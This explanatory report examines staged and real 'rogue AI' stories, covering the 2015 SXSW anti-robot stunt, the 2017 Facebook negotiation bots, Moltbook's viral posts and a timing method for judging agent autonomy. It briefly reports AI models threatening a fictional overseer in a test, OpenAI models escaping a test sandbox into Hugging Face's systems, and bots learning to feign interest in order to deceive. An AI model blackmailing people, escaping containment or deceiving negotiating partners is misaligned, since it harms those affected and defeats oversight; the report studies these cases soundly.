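# Publicity stunts that present AI agents as rogue: how to recognise them and what they do to beliefs about AI risk

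## What counts as a rogue AI stunt

A rogue AI stunt is a story, post or public event that people arrange to make an AI system seem to act against human wishes, usually to draw attention to a product, a company or a cause. Since early 2026, stories have circulated widely about AI agents plotting against people, founding religions, hiring humans or escaping from their makers. People with something to sell wrote or directed some of these stories. Other stories described real failures, which many observers dismissed as marketing. Telling the staged stories from the real ones requires defining some terms first, because nearly every word in a phrase like "autonomous AI agent goes rogue" has more than one meaning.

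### Agents and their operators

In this report, an AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Researchers have not agreed on a standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while its competitor Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. They point out that the term covers a program that calls a tool, a program that pursues an objective over many steps and a program that adapts its behaviour over time. Readers of a news report that "an AI agent" did something therefore cannot tell how much the software could have done alone.

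The operator is the person or company that sets up an agent, writes its instructions and can make it act. Operators set the agent's goal, choose its tools, decide when it runs and write its configuration files, the text files that hold its personality, rules and schedule. Much of this work is ordinary writing. OpenClaw is a free program for running one's own agent. Its *Agent workspace* documentation lists SOUL.md, which covers persona, tone and boundaries and which the software loads at the start of every session. AGENTS.md holds the operating rules. HEARTBEAT.md is a short checklist for "heartbeat" runs, when the software runs the agent without a message from its operator. TOOLS.md holds notes about tools but doesn't control which ones the agent can use. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the research group Bau Lab, describes the files together as a scaffold that gives a language model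 a lasting identity and memory.

These files can make an instruction look like initiative. Under one OpenClaw template, the agent should contact its operator when it has found something interesting or has said nothing for more than eight hours, and should keep quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless the matter is urgent. An owner who gets an unprompted message may think the agent chose to write, when it may only have been following that instruction. The template also allows the agent to do some work without asking, including revising its own long-term memory file, so some of the text in the workspace can come from the agent rather than a person.

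Autonomy is a matter of degree. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from the agent's capability. They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Their "operator" is a user who steers the work step by step, which is narrower than the sense above.) They compare the levels using the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At the second, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, then both work in parallel, and the user can take over at any time. At the third, the agent plans and carries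 out the work and asks the user for preferences and feedback, but the user may be unable to take over. At the highest level, the user only observes.

This scale rates a whole system, but a viral story is usually about one action, so it matters how far the agent chose that action and how far a person specified it. An agent that runs unattended for a month can still post one sentence that its operator dictated, and that may be the sentence in the screenshot.

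### Four kinds of episode

An episode is fabricated if the AI action never happened or a person performed it. Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post, provides an example. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one of the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private channels showed a post that did not exist.

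In a directed episode, an AI does produce the words or the action, but only because a person told it to, and someone lets the audience think otherwise. For example, an operator might instruct an agent to post a manifesto against humanity and then share the post as the agent's own idea. Two more of the Moltbook screenshots led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. That fits a directed episode, although a link to a seller does not by itself prove who wrote a post.

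In a provoked episode, researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will misbehave, and it does. They might give the model access to a fictional company's mailbox, plant a message about the company's plan to replace the model, and find that the model threatens the sender.

An unplanned incident is harmful or unauthorised behaviour that the operator neither asked for nor expected. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

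Some cases are hard to classify. According to *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026), the OpenAI test set the models to find and exploit software flaws, so the researchers had asked for the hacking inside the test and only the hacking outside it was unplanned. A single directed post can also start a thread of undirected ones. Dhruv Batra, an AI researcher whom Kahn interviewed, points out that outsiders don't know how much prompting went into a given bot's post, and once one bot has posted about robot consciousness, every bot that reads the post can use it in a reply.

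Whether an episode happened is a separate question from whether someone used it as marketing. Furze mentions a report by the security firm Dream that up to eight agents, running in parallel over four days, had compromised 85 government accounts in the Asia-Pacific region. A security firm has a commercial interest in news of an attack, but that does not mean the attack didn't happen. Similarly, a company can publicise its own model's real failure as evidence of how powerful the model is. If attackers directed the agents in Dream's report at the government, the agents did what their operators wanted, and the episode belongs to none of the four kinds.

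### Two senses of "rogue"

In the strict sense, a rogue AI is one that has escaped and is evading human control. People also use "rogue" loosely for any AI that acts against its operator's wishes, even in a small matter. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) uses the word in this loose sense.

Writers switch between the loose and strict senses of "rogue". Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* opens with the statement that AI has already gone rogue "on numerous occasions", and quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the likely "robustness of rogue deployments". Robustness here means how well a deployment would withstand people trying to stop it, so METR's phrase is close to the strict sense. A reader who takes both phrases to mean the same thing will conclude that AI systems have escaped many times.

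Some critics want journalists to stop calling AI agents "rogue". The Associated Press warned reporters in September 2026 that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. Anika Collier Navaroli, who wrote that column, compares the Hugging Face agents to a young relative of hers. The child got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number, and nobody would call that escaping containment. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that the label lets companies avoid responsibility.

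In the strict sense, none of the summer's incidents involved a rogue AI, but a hurried reader can take this to mean that nothing happened. Furze also argues that none of them involved a rogue AI, and thinks the absence of one is exactly why the incidents should worry people.

### Stop the Robots, 2015

Companies used fear of AI to sell things well before today's AI agents existed. On 14 March 2015, about two dozen people, many in blue "Stop the Robots" T-shirts, demonstrated outside the convention centre in Austin, Texas, during South by Southwest (SXSW), an annual festival of film, technology and music. They chanted "I say robot, you say no-bot!" and carried signs reading "Humans are the future". Their spokesman called himself Adam Mason. The organisers faked the protesters' alarm, but no AI took part and the organisers did not pretend that one had, so the protest is a precursor to the modern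 stunt rather than an example of it.

Most of the press reported the protest as real. Gizmodo's *Activists Stage Anti-AI Protest At SXSW*, which ran on the site's io9 blog, relayed a USA Today report and suggested that the movement "may be the start of a larger trend". UPI (2015), which put the event on the Sunday, said it "wasn't a joke, but a serious attempt to raise awareness" of the risks of AI. The Register (2015) also covered it as a real protest, TechCrunch interviewed the protesters, and BBC radio put "Mason" on air under that name. Reason's *Anti-Robot Protesters Take to SXSW* was more doubtful, and said the protest read like a prank or a promotion for the film *Ex Machina*.

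The Next Web's *Lies, damned lies and robots at SXSW* (2015) reports that USA Today asked the spokesman whether it was a publicity stunt, and that he said it was not. The article's reporter was present for the exchange.

Gizmodo's *Yep, That Anti-Robot Protest At SXSW Was A Marketing Stunt* describes the routine checks by io9 staff that exposed the protest. Someone had registered the group's web address through an anonymising service, and the group had left no trace older than a week. The earliest articles named its leader as Preston Cone, of the Austin branch of a Washington organisation. By the day of the march, it had become a local student group with a new spokesman, Adam Mason. The University of Texas registrar had no student by that name, and the only Adam Mason io9 could find in the area was apparently someone else. The staff suspected that a film studio was behind the protest. The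 spokesman then admitted that he was Adam Williams, an engineer at TenthBit, and that the company had organised the protest to promote Quiver, a dating app in which other users, rather than an algorithm, pick the matches.

Williams said that the company had meant to leak the truth the next day, but its marketing team asked him to wait once the coverage grew. TenthBit announced Quiver on the protest's website on Monday 16 March. Edmunds (2015), in *Dating App Quiver Stages Anti-Technology PR Protest at SXSW*, says this announcement made reporters realise the protest was a stunt, though people at io9 had doubts before they heard of Quiver.

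It is unclear whether the stunt helped the company. The Register refused to name the app in its update, and TechCrunch also left the name out. Entrepreneur's *SXSW* concluded that the buzz about the protest had drowned out the product. But UPI and International Business Times both named Quiver and explained what it did. Williams told International Business Times that the company had thought it "would be fun to stage a little protest".

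### The Facebook negotiation bots, 2017

A larger scare two years later involved no hoaxer. In June 2017, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) presented programs that had learned to haggle. Most of the team worked at Facebook's AI research group. Two agents saw the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, adding up to ten points, and they had to exchange messages to agree on a split. If they failed, both scored zero.

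The researchers first trained a model to imitate people, using 5,808 human negotiations. Then they had it practise against another model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward for each word depended on the points the agent won in the final deal, not on whether the word was good English. When both agents learned at once, they drifted away from human language, as Facebook disclosed in its blog post of 14 June. To prevent this, the researchers froze one agent, so that the other always practised against a partner that still wrote like a person, and added one update on human dialogues after every four of reinforcement learning.

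On 14 July, Fast Co. Design published a sample of the drifted language, in which one bot said that balls had zero "to me to me to me" and kept repeating the phrase. Batra, one of the researchers, explained in the article that an agent could use repetition to count, for example by saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was an existential risk, and within two weeks he and Mark Zuckerberg were quarrelling about it in public.

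Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces the coverage that followed. On 29 July, the website Inquisitr tied the sample to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times drew on Inquisitr, the Indian news agency IANS drew on Tech Times, and most of the Indian press drew on IANS. IANS also got the order of events wrong. McKay (2017), in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, collected some of the headlines, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language".

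Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". He confirmed that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots strayed from English, and had changed the method. The press invented the fear behind that decision. A spokesperson said in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the team stopped because a private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Co. Design article, conceded that reprogramming the bots had probably meant shutting them down for a moment, and added that "literalism is difficult" here. The best evidence against a panic is that Facebook had published both the drift from English and the remedy some six weeks before the headlines.

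Corrections came quickly, but the story kept circulating. The Independent's article about the shutdown now includes a line denying that the researchers were afraid. In *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, Sorokopud (2021) rebutted posts that still paired the story with pictures of sinister robots. By 2026, Batra suspected that language models had been trained on the old coverage, so agents that now post about secret languages may partly be imitating news stories about his bots.

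Another result in the paper deserved more attention. The agents sometimes feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" it later. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", but none of the headlines McKay quotes mentions the deception.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reader of such stories can believe something that people staged or garbled, or dismiss something that happened. Asking for more proof makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, so no general attitude protects against both. Someone who believed every alarming report in March 2015 would have taken the Austin stunt, a website and some T-shirts, for a political movement. A reader who assumes that such stories are always marketing would avoid that mistake but would be wrong about the Facebook story, where the drift in language was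 real and the company had nothing to gain from the headlines. That reader would be most wrong about the Hugging Face intrusion, which, as Furze recounts, the victim made public five days before OpenAI admitted that the models were its own.

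## Tracing a viral claim to its source

Most people who come across a story about a rogue AI agent see a copy, such as a screenshot or a news article about one. The first check is to look for the original, which takes little technical skill and sometimes reveals that there isn't one. Moltbook is a good example to learn from because its early posts alarmed many people, and several journalists and researchers tried to trace them to their source.

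### Moltbook from launch to sale

Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. The site works much like Reddit, with topic forums where accounts post, comment and vote, but people may only read. Schlicht had his OpenClaw agent build it and said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code".

*Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) explains that an agent needs a person's help to join Moltbook. An OpenClaw user tells an agent to look at the site, and the agent can then open an account. The user claims the agent by posting a code from Moltbook on their social media account. After that, the agent can post through the site's API (the channel that programs use to send it data) without anyone approving each post. The developer Willison quotes the instructions that brought agents back, which were to fetch a file from moltbook.com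 every four hours and follow whatever it contained.

According to Field, the site's claimed number of agents grew from more than 30,000 on Friday 30 January to more than 1.5 million by the following Monday. But Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports a little over 124,000 posts at that stage. Any reader could have divided one figure by the other at the time and found that more than nine in ten of the claimed agents cannot have started a thread.

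The security company Wiz got a better count by accident. *Hacking Moltbook*, its report, says the site's database listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The typical owner probably had far fewer, because Moltbook set no limit on sign-ups and a handful of people running a simple loop could have produced most of the total. Wiz's count disproves the claim about size, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts, since a person with 88 agents could let them all post without intervening. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) later found about 185,000 active agents in a collection of more than four million posts. By June the site itself listed about 207,000 agents with verified owners, out of nearly 2.9 million registered.

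The screenshots that made Moltbook famous spread over the weekend of 31 January. Platformer describes one thread in which an agent posted that "the humans are screenshotting us" and others proposed a language only agents could read. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post calling for private spaces where people could not watch. Reason (2026) quotes a New York Post headline saying that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall".

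That same Saturday, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that strangers could post as any agent on the site. The hacker Jameson O'Reilly had found the flaw. Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a database service. Sites that use Supabase put a public key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads, which is safe as long as the site also restricts which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no working restrictions, so a visitor could read every agent's secret key and use it to post as that agent. 404 Media confirmed this by changing O'Reilly's account, with his permission. O'Reilly said two lines of database code would have prevented it. He had already written to Schlicht about a different flaw, and Schlicht had replied that he would give an AI whatever O'Reilly sent him.

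Wiz found the same security flaw independently and reported it to Schlicht at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. His first fix, at 23:29, hid the agents' keys, but outsiders could still rewrite any post. Wiz showed this by replacing the text of a live post with the words "responsible disclosure test". Schlicht blocked the rewriting at 00:44 on 1 February and secured the last exposed database tables at 01:00. The site went offline during the repairs and came back with new keys for every agent.

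Wiz's report also has some bearing on the scare about secret channels. Moltbook already let agents send each other private messages, and it stored them unencrypted, so Wiz could access all 4,060 private conversations. Wiz reports that some contained passwords for other services. It mentions no plots, but it was looking for security holes and may not have checked the messages for plots.

Later in February, Moltbook added a test to keep people out. The test is a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text that a language model can read much faster than a person can. Anyone can get past it with a script that sends the puzzle to a language model.

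Six weeks after the launch, Meta bought the site, which is still running, for an undisclosed sum. AP's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) confirms the purchase and reports that Meta also hired the founders. Meta's statement praised Moltbook's novel ideas in a "rapidly developing space". Before the sale, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said he did not find Moltbook particularly interesting, though it amused him that humans were sneaking in.

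### Finding the post and checking that it exists

Tracing a claim means looking for the original post, confirming that it exists, identifying the account's owner and what the owner sells, and asking whether a person could have posted it.

Each post on Moltbook has its own web address, so anyone who shares a screenshot of a real post can usually supply a link. The original post also shows what the screenshot left out, such as the date, the replies and surrounding posts. A news article is secondhand too, and may be based on other articles, as most of the Indian reports that Facebook had panicked were.

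Harlan Stewart took these steps with the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. He found that two showed posts tied to sellers of messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. Kahn's report of this finding traces back to Stewart's post on X, which 9to5Mac reproduces. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. A story about conspiring agents would have supported his employer's warnings, so his debunking deserves some extra trust.

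According to Platformer, many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook that weekend were also false, including one about a leaked credit card.

A failed search is good evidence of a fake but not proof, because people delete things. Within a few hours, Moltbook's staff removed the post that Wiz had altered, and anyone who searched for it the next day would have found nothing. Reason was more careful than Stewart and wrote that the third post "may have never existed". Finding a post doesn't prove much about its author, because until 00:44 UTC on 1 February, any outsider who knew about the security hole could have changed the text of an agent's post.

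Some claims leave nothing public to find. In spring 2026, people shared screenshots that seemed to show McDonald's customer-service chatbot solving a programming problem, then politely asking whether the user wanted McNuggets or a burger. The joke was that nobody needed to pay for an AI model any more. A chat between a customer and a company has no web address, so only the company can look it up. V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake* recounts what happened when Fast Company looked into the story: McDonald's had carried out an internal investigation and found no evidence that the exchange had taken place, and the images were apparently fabrications. McDonald's had an obvious reason to deny the story, so its word is weaker evidence than a missing post on a public site. The case for a fake is stronger for a similar image of Chipotle's chatbot from a month earlier, which someone had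 confirmed was Photoshopped. (V8 Global is itself unreliable on the date, and puts the McDonald's story in late 2024.)

Despite the correction, *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026) presents the story as a real failure on the blog of NeuralTrust, which sells AI security. The page cites a post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, and adds the Chipotle story, also a fake, as a further case "confirming this is a systemic industry risk". NeuralTrust updated the page in October 2026 but left the story in. Users really can steer some customer-service chatbots off topic, which helps explain why the images were so easy to believe.

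### Identifying the owner and the product

Moltbook made this step easy. Owners had to claim their agents through a social media account, and the site displayed the owner's X handle on the agent's profile. A reader could go from the alarming post to the agent's profile, then to the owner's X account, and then to whatever the owner was advertising.

Many people have something to sell, so a bot owner's product is more telling when it closely fits the post. Reason reports that the bot that suggested agents should invent their own language belonged to a man marketing a messaging app for AIs. A post saying that agents need a private way to talk is close to an advertisement for such an app. The connection would mean much less if he had sold accounting software.

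Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives more examples from the first weekend. An agent called Eudaemon_0, one of the best known on the site, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and the app it favoured was the work of its own human user. Another agent, Otto, wrote about freeing agents from their technical limits and was connected to a product called OttoAI. A third offered other agents a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one seems to have done so and collected the money. (Some owners also stood to gain from crypto tokens named after their agents.)

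The link between an agent and its supposed owner can be false. O'Reilly told Field how he had set up a verified Moltbook account for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He talked to Grok on X until it posted the code phrase that Moltbook used for verification, then claimed the account for himself. Moltbook's check showed only that Grok's X account had posted the phrase. Alexander recognised an affectionate post about Musk from "Grok" as a fake because Grok did not have the kind of software an agent needs to post on Moltbook.

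### Asking whether a person could have posted it

People could put words on Moltbook in several ways, the simplest of which was to tell an agent what to write. The Daily Dot describes an X user, @KookCapitalLLC, who published screenshots showing how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". This would have been a directed episode if the user had not disclosed their role.

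A person could also post without an agent. Wiz found that anyone could send a post to the site with a basic web request, and that Moltbook could not tell an AI from "a human with a script". Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026) mentions a Wired reporter who easily posed as a bot. Until the repairs of 31 January and 1 February, a person could also post through somebody else's agent or edit its existing posts. According to O'Reilly, Karpathy's agent was exposed in this way.

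A person could have written any post from that first weekend, so asking whether one could have doesn't separate the fakes from the genuine posts. It does show that a screenshot from the site can prove little about who wrote the post. 404 Media concluded that it was "impossible to know" how many of the posts had come from an AI. O'Reilly told Field that measuring the share was "close to impossible", because the site receives only the finished text and has no record of what produced it.

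Showing that a person could have written a viral post does not show that a person did. Neither 404 Media nor Wiz reports that anyone used the open database to plant a viral post. Sceptics assumed that people were behind Moltbook posts as readily as believers assumed that agents were. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai says that on the site "nothing happens without explicit human direction". People do set up the agents and write their prompts, but a running agent could visit on its schedule and post with nobody looking. Greyling's statement is therefore too strong if it means that a person directed each post. He also has a commercial interest, because Kore.ai builds agent systems for business customers.

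### Tracing the debunkings

A debunking can be distorted in the same way as a scare. Stewart wrote that two of the screenshots were linked to people marketing apps. 9to5Mac introduced his post by saying he had found that the widely cited posts "were fake", but he had shown this for one of them at most. Field, who interviewed him, kept closer to the evidence and reported that some of the viral posts seemed to be written by humans, or at least to follow their directions.

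The best-known debunking concerns the post that Karpathy shared. Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026) reports it as a finding by MIT Technology Review and quotes the magazine's sentence that the post "was written by a human pretending to be a bot". The quoted passage does not explain how anyone established this. MIT Technology Review has since changed the wording, but Business Today's article preserves the original. In the part of its article that Schneier quotes, MIT Technology Review bases its broader claim about humans posing as bots on what "many people have pointed out". The magazine is reporting other people's findings there, so its claim is not a separate confirmation of Stewart's.

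The two findings may concern the same post. The post in Karpathy's screenshot includes a complaint about performing for "whoever's watching the feed", and Alexander quotes Eudaemon_0 on the need for messages safe from "humans watching the feed". If the post was Eudaemon_0's, as the similar phrasing suggests, we know that the agent's owner made a messaging app, but that doesn't show he typed the post.

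Complex reports that Peter Girnus claimed on X to have written the post. His claim is unverified, and it fits badly with the account in which the post advertised somebody's app. People can invent a confession as easily as a hoax, and for the same attention, so a confession has to go through the four steps too.

### What tracing cannot settle

Suppose a reader has confirmed that Eudaemon_0's posts exist, that the account has a known owner, and that the owner makes the product the posts recommend. At least three histories would leave this same public evidence. The owner may have written the posts himself. He may have told the agent to promote his app and let it choose the words. Or the agent may have helped him with the app every day, kept notes about the app in its memory files, and mentioned it on Moltbook without being asked.

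Alexander leans towards the last of these, and calls the case one of "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct control by the owner. On that reading, the agent did write the posts, and it was advertising its owner's product. Readers would then be wrong to take the posts for a rebellion, or to dismiss them as human work because the owner had a motive.

Many posts probably fall between those an owner dictated and those an agent wrote independently. Alexander searched X for the prompts that people had given their Moltbook agents and found only four people or agents willing to discuss them. Most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". An owner who gives such an instruction is asking for attention without choosing what the agent will say, and may be surprised when it writes a manifesto. Alexander points out that four is a tiny sample, and the owners who gave more detailed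 orders had the least reason to publish them.

An owner's word can't settle whether an agent acted on its own. The man whose agent founded Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion, maintained that it had happened "while I slept". Alexander doubted him because the religion had kept going for days, while the best models of the time could manage only tasks that would take a person about four hours. He admitted that he had no conclusive evidence, and he expected his argument to weaken quickly because the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every five months.

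Stewart examined only three screenshots, chosen because they were the most viral. Those are the posts that someone with a product to promote would have worked hardest on, so they are a poor guide to the other 124,000. Stewart did not generalise his result to all AI agents. He told Field that scheming by AI systems is "a real thing that we should care about", but that Moltbook was "just not a very clean experiment" for observing it, because owners can steer their agents with prompts.

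The agent's prompts, its configuration files and the log of what it did before it posted would settle a case. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer (Fortune, 2026), so the owner, who is the person with the motive to mislead, normally holds those records. Unless the owner releases them, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as how regularly the account posts.

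## Estimating how much an agent did by itself

Timing is the indirect sign that outsiders have used most. A program on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in to give it orders should make those intervals less regular. About two weeks after Moltbook opened, Ning Li (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

### How Li's method works

OpenClaw agents visit Moltbook on a schedule, with visits at first at least four hours apart. On each visit, an agent reads the site, may post or comment, and then goes dormant. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly steady intervals. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the gaps between posts uneven.

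Li measured how unevenly each agent posted by calculating the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its consecutive posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean allows an agent that posts every hour to be compared with one that posts every six hours.

If the gaps between an agent's actions are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours, the mean is 4.0 hours and the sample standard deviation is about 0.16 hours. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore about 0.04. Gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 1.3 hours have a similar mean, 5.0 hours, but a sample standard deviation of about 6.2 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.24. Events that happen purely at random, at a constant average rate, have a coefficient of 1.

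Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous, agents above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. Li excluded comments because an agent can comment immediately when another agent mentions it. Li also dropped gaps of less than a second, which probably came from duplicates, and required at least five posts from each agent.

The data covered Moltbook's first fourteen days, with 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents. Of the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The 54.8% is a share of agents, not of posts, and represents about 5,400 agents, fewer than one in ten of all those in the data.

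### Where the viral themes began

Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines. For each, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest matching post or comment, and checked the timing of the account that wrote it.

A second test used the shutdown that followed the security breach described earlier. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected any theme that depended on human effort to fade afterwards. Li classed a theme as "likely human-seeded" if its first author scored above 1.0 or if its share of posts fell by more than half.

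| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular (above 1.0) | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular (above 1.0) | 2.9-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular (above 1.0) | 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Likely human-seeded |
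| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The "my human" posts got their own verdict because Moltbook's instruction file had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", and stressed that none of them began with a clearly autonomous agent. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six agents that started the stories, and few agents on the site counted as autonomous. Four classifiable agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time.

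The declines after the shutdown are also hard to interpret. Talk of "my human", which Li attributes to the platform's instructions, fell further than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people. The keywords were broad too, with "humans are" counted as hostility and "existence" as consciousness. The first post matched for consciousness was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, so its author may have had nothing to do with the threads that alarmed people.

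Li also sometimes relied on style. The founding post of Crustafarianism announced that 63 prophet seats remained. Li saw "the hallmarks of human creative composition" in the post, but language models easily write this sort of joke.

### Other causes of irregular timing

In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) accepts that regular posting is a sign of automation but lists several reasons an automated agent might post irregularly. Another agent may mention it, the site may limit its requests, or its owner may shut the laptop or run out of credit with the model provider. An agent can also visit Moltbook and decide not to post.

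That last possibility has a large effect on the score. If an agent visits on a perfect schedule but posts on each visit with probability *p*, independently of its other visits, its coefficient of variation is the square root of 1 − *p*. An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71, which counts as unclear under Li's method. To score below 0.5, it has to post on more than 75% of its visits.

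Moltbook also changed the schedule during the fortnight Li studied. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the interval between visits fell from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February. An agent that obeyed its instructions throughout, with ten four-hour gaps followed by ten half-hour gaps, would score about 0.8.

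The shutdown could distort the scores even more. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the gap that the shutdown left in every returning agent's record. If that gap stayed in and lasted 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, an agent whose sixty other gaps were each exactly four hours would score 1.1 and count as human-influenced. The start and end times in Li's methods section are about 68 hours apart, which would raise the score to 1.6.

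Li's results for shorter periods are consistent with this problem. The autonomous share was 47.9% for 3–6 February and 39.3% for 7–10 February, far above the 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Li attributes the difference to some agents looking regular over a few days but irregular over two weeks, which may be part of the reason. The shutdown cannot explain everything, because the share was lowest, at 9.2%, in the days before the site reopened.

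### Li's checks on the method

Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, so one check was whether irregular timing went together with other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language or an owner's X account with no followers. Timing was almost unrelated to either content or ownership, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.04 for both. Li takes this to mean that the three signals capture different sides of human influence, but it could also mean that irregular timing has little to do with human influence.

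Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown, but gives two conflicting accounts of it. In one, the human-operated agents came back first. Li's evidence is that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. (Li reports 54.8% for the same category elsewhere and does not explain the difference.) In the other, autonomous agents made up nearly half of the active accounts on 3–6 February because they "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators did.

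Both shares could be right, since they cover different lengths of time. But the explanations contradict each other, and the second also contradicts Li's statement that every agent's key had been reset. The shutdown did not test the method if either order of return would have confirmed it.

The 87.7% may also be circular, because accounts that returned within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, and the long gap alone could have pushed them above 1.0. The site may not have been down for the whole period, since Li counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when Moltbook was supposedly offline.

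Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns in a note that errors may remain. The method shows that many Moltbook agents posted at irregular intervals, but this does not establish that people were prompting most of them.

### Automated does not mean independent

Regular timing is better evidence than irregular timing. Lewis writes, "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." But regular timing shows only that software is doing the posting. If an owner instructs an agent to advertise an app every four hours, the coefficient will be near zero even though every post is the owner's idea.

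Li's data include a clear case of automation under human control. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, and posted nearly all of them on that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was running all four. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which counts somewhat against a single operator, but few people would conclude that four agents were acting on their own initiative.

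Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient but drew the opposite conclusion from high values. They took the 100 most active agents that were still posting in early March and found 99 irregular, with scores above 0.7. They still judged the accounts automated, because the typical gap between actions was less than four minutes and often less than one. The busiest account had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, so they do not replicate Li's test, but they show that a script can produce a high coefficient by working in bursts and then sitting idle. The coefficient measures only how even the gaps are, so it does not measure speed, the most obvious sign of a machine.

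Lewis used posting speed to study individual agents. One of them, Dominus, wrote a post called "Error Correction is Everywhere", which matches Li's description of the first consciousness post. On the night that post appeared, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. If it is the post Li described, the account Li treated as a probable human source was publishing faster than anyone could type.

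Another was Eudaemon_0, the agent that promoted its owner's messaging app. It published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. The owner was therefore very unlikely to have been typing its comments into the site, but he could still have told the agent to promote the app.

A third agent, void_watcher, replied to three comments three minutes after they appeared, posting the replies within about a second of each other. Each reply addressed the content of its comment, so nobody could have prepared them in advance. Lewis thinks the most likely explanation is that the agent composed them in one run and sent them as a batch.

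Another approach is to look for a human's day. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applies Li's measure to 10,659 pairs of agents and owners, together with a second test that flags an account if it meets three of four conditions:

- Less than 10% of its posts fall between midnight and 8:00 in US Eastern time.
- It goes silent for more than 12 hours at a stretch.
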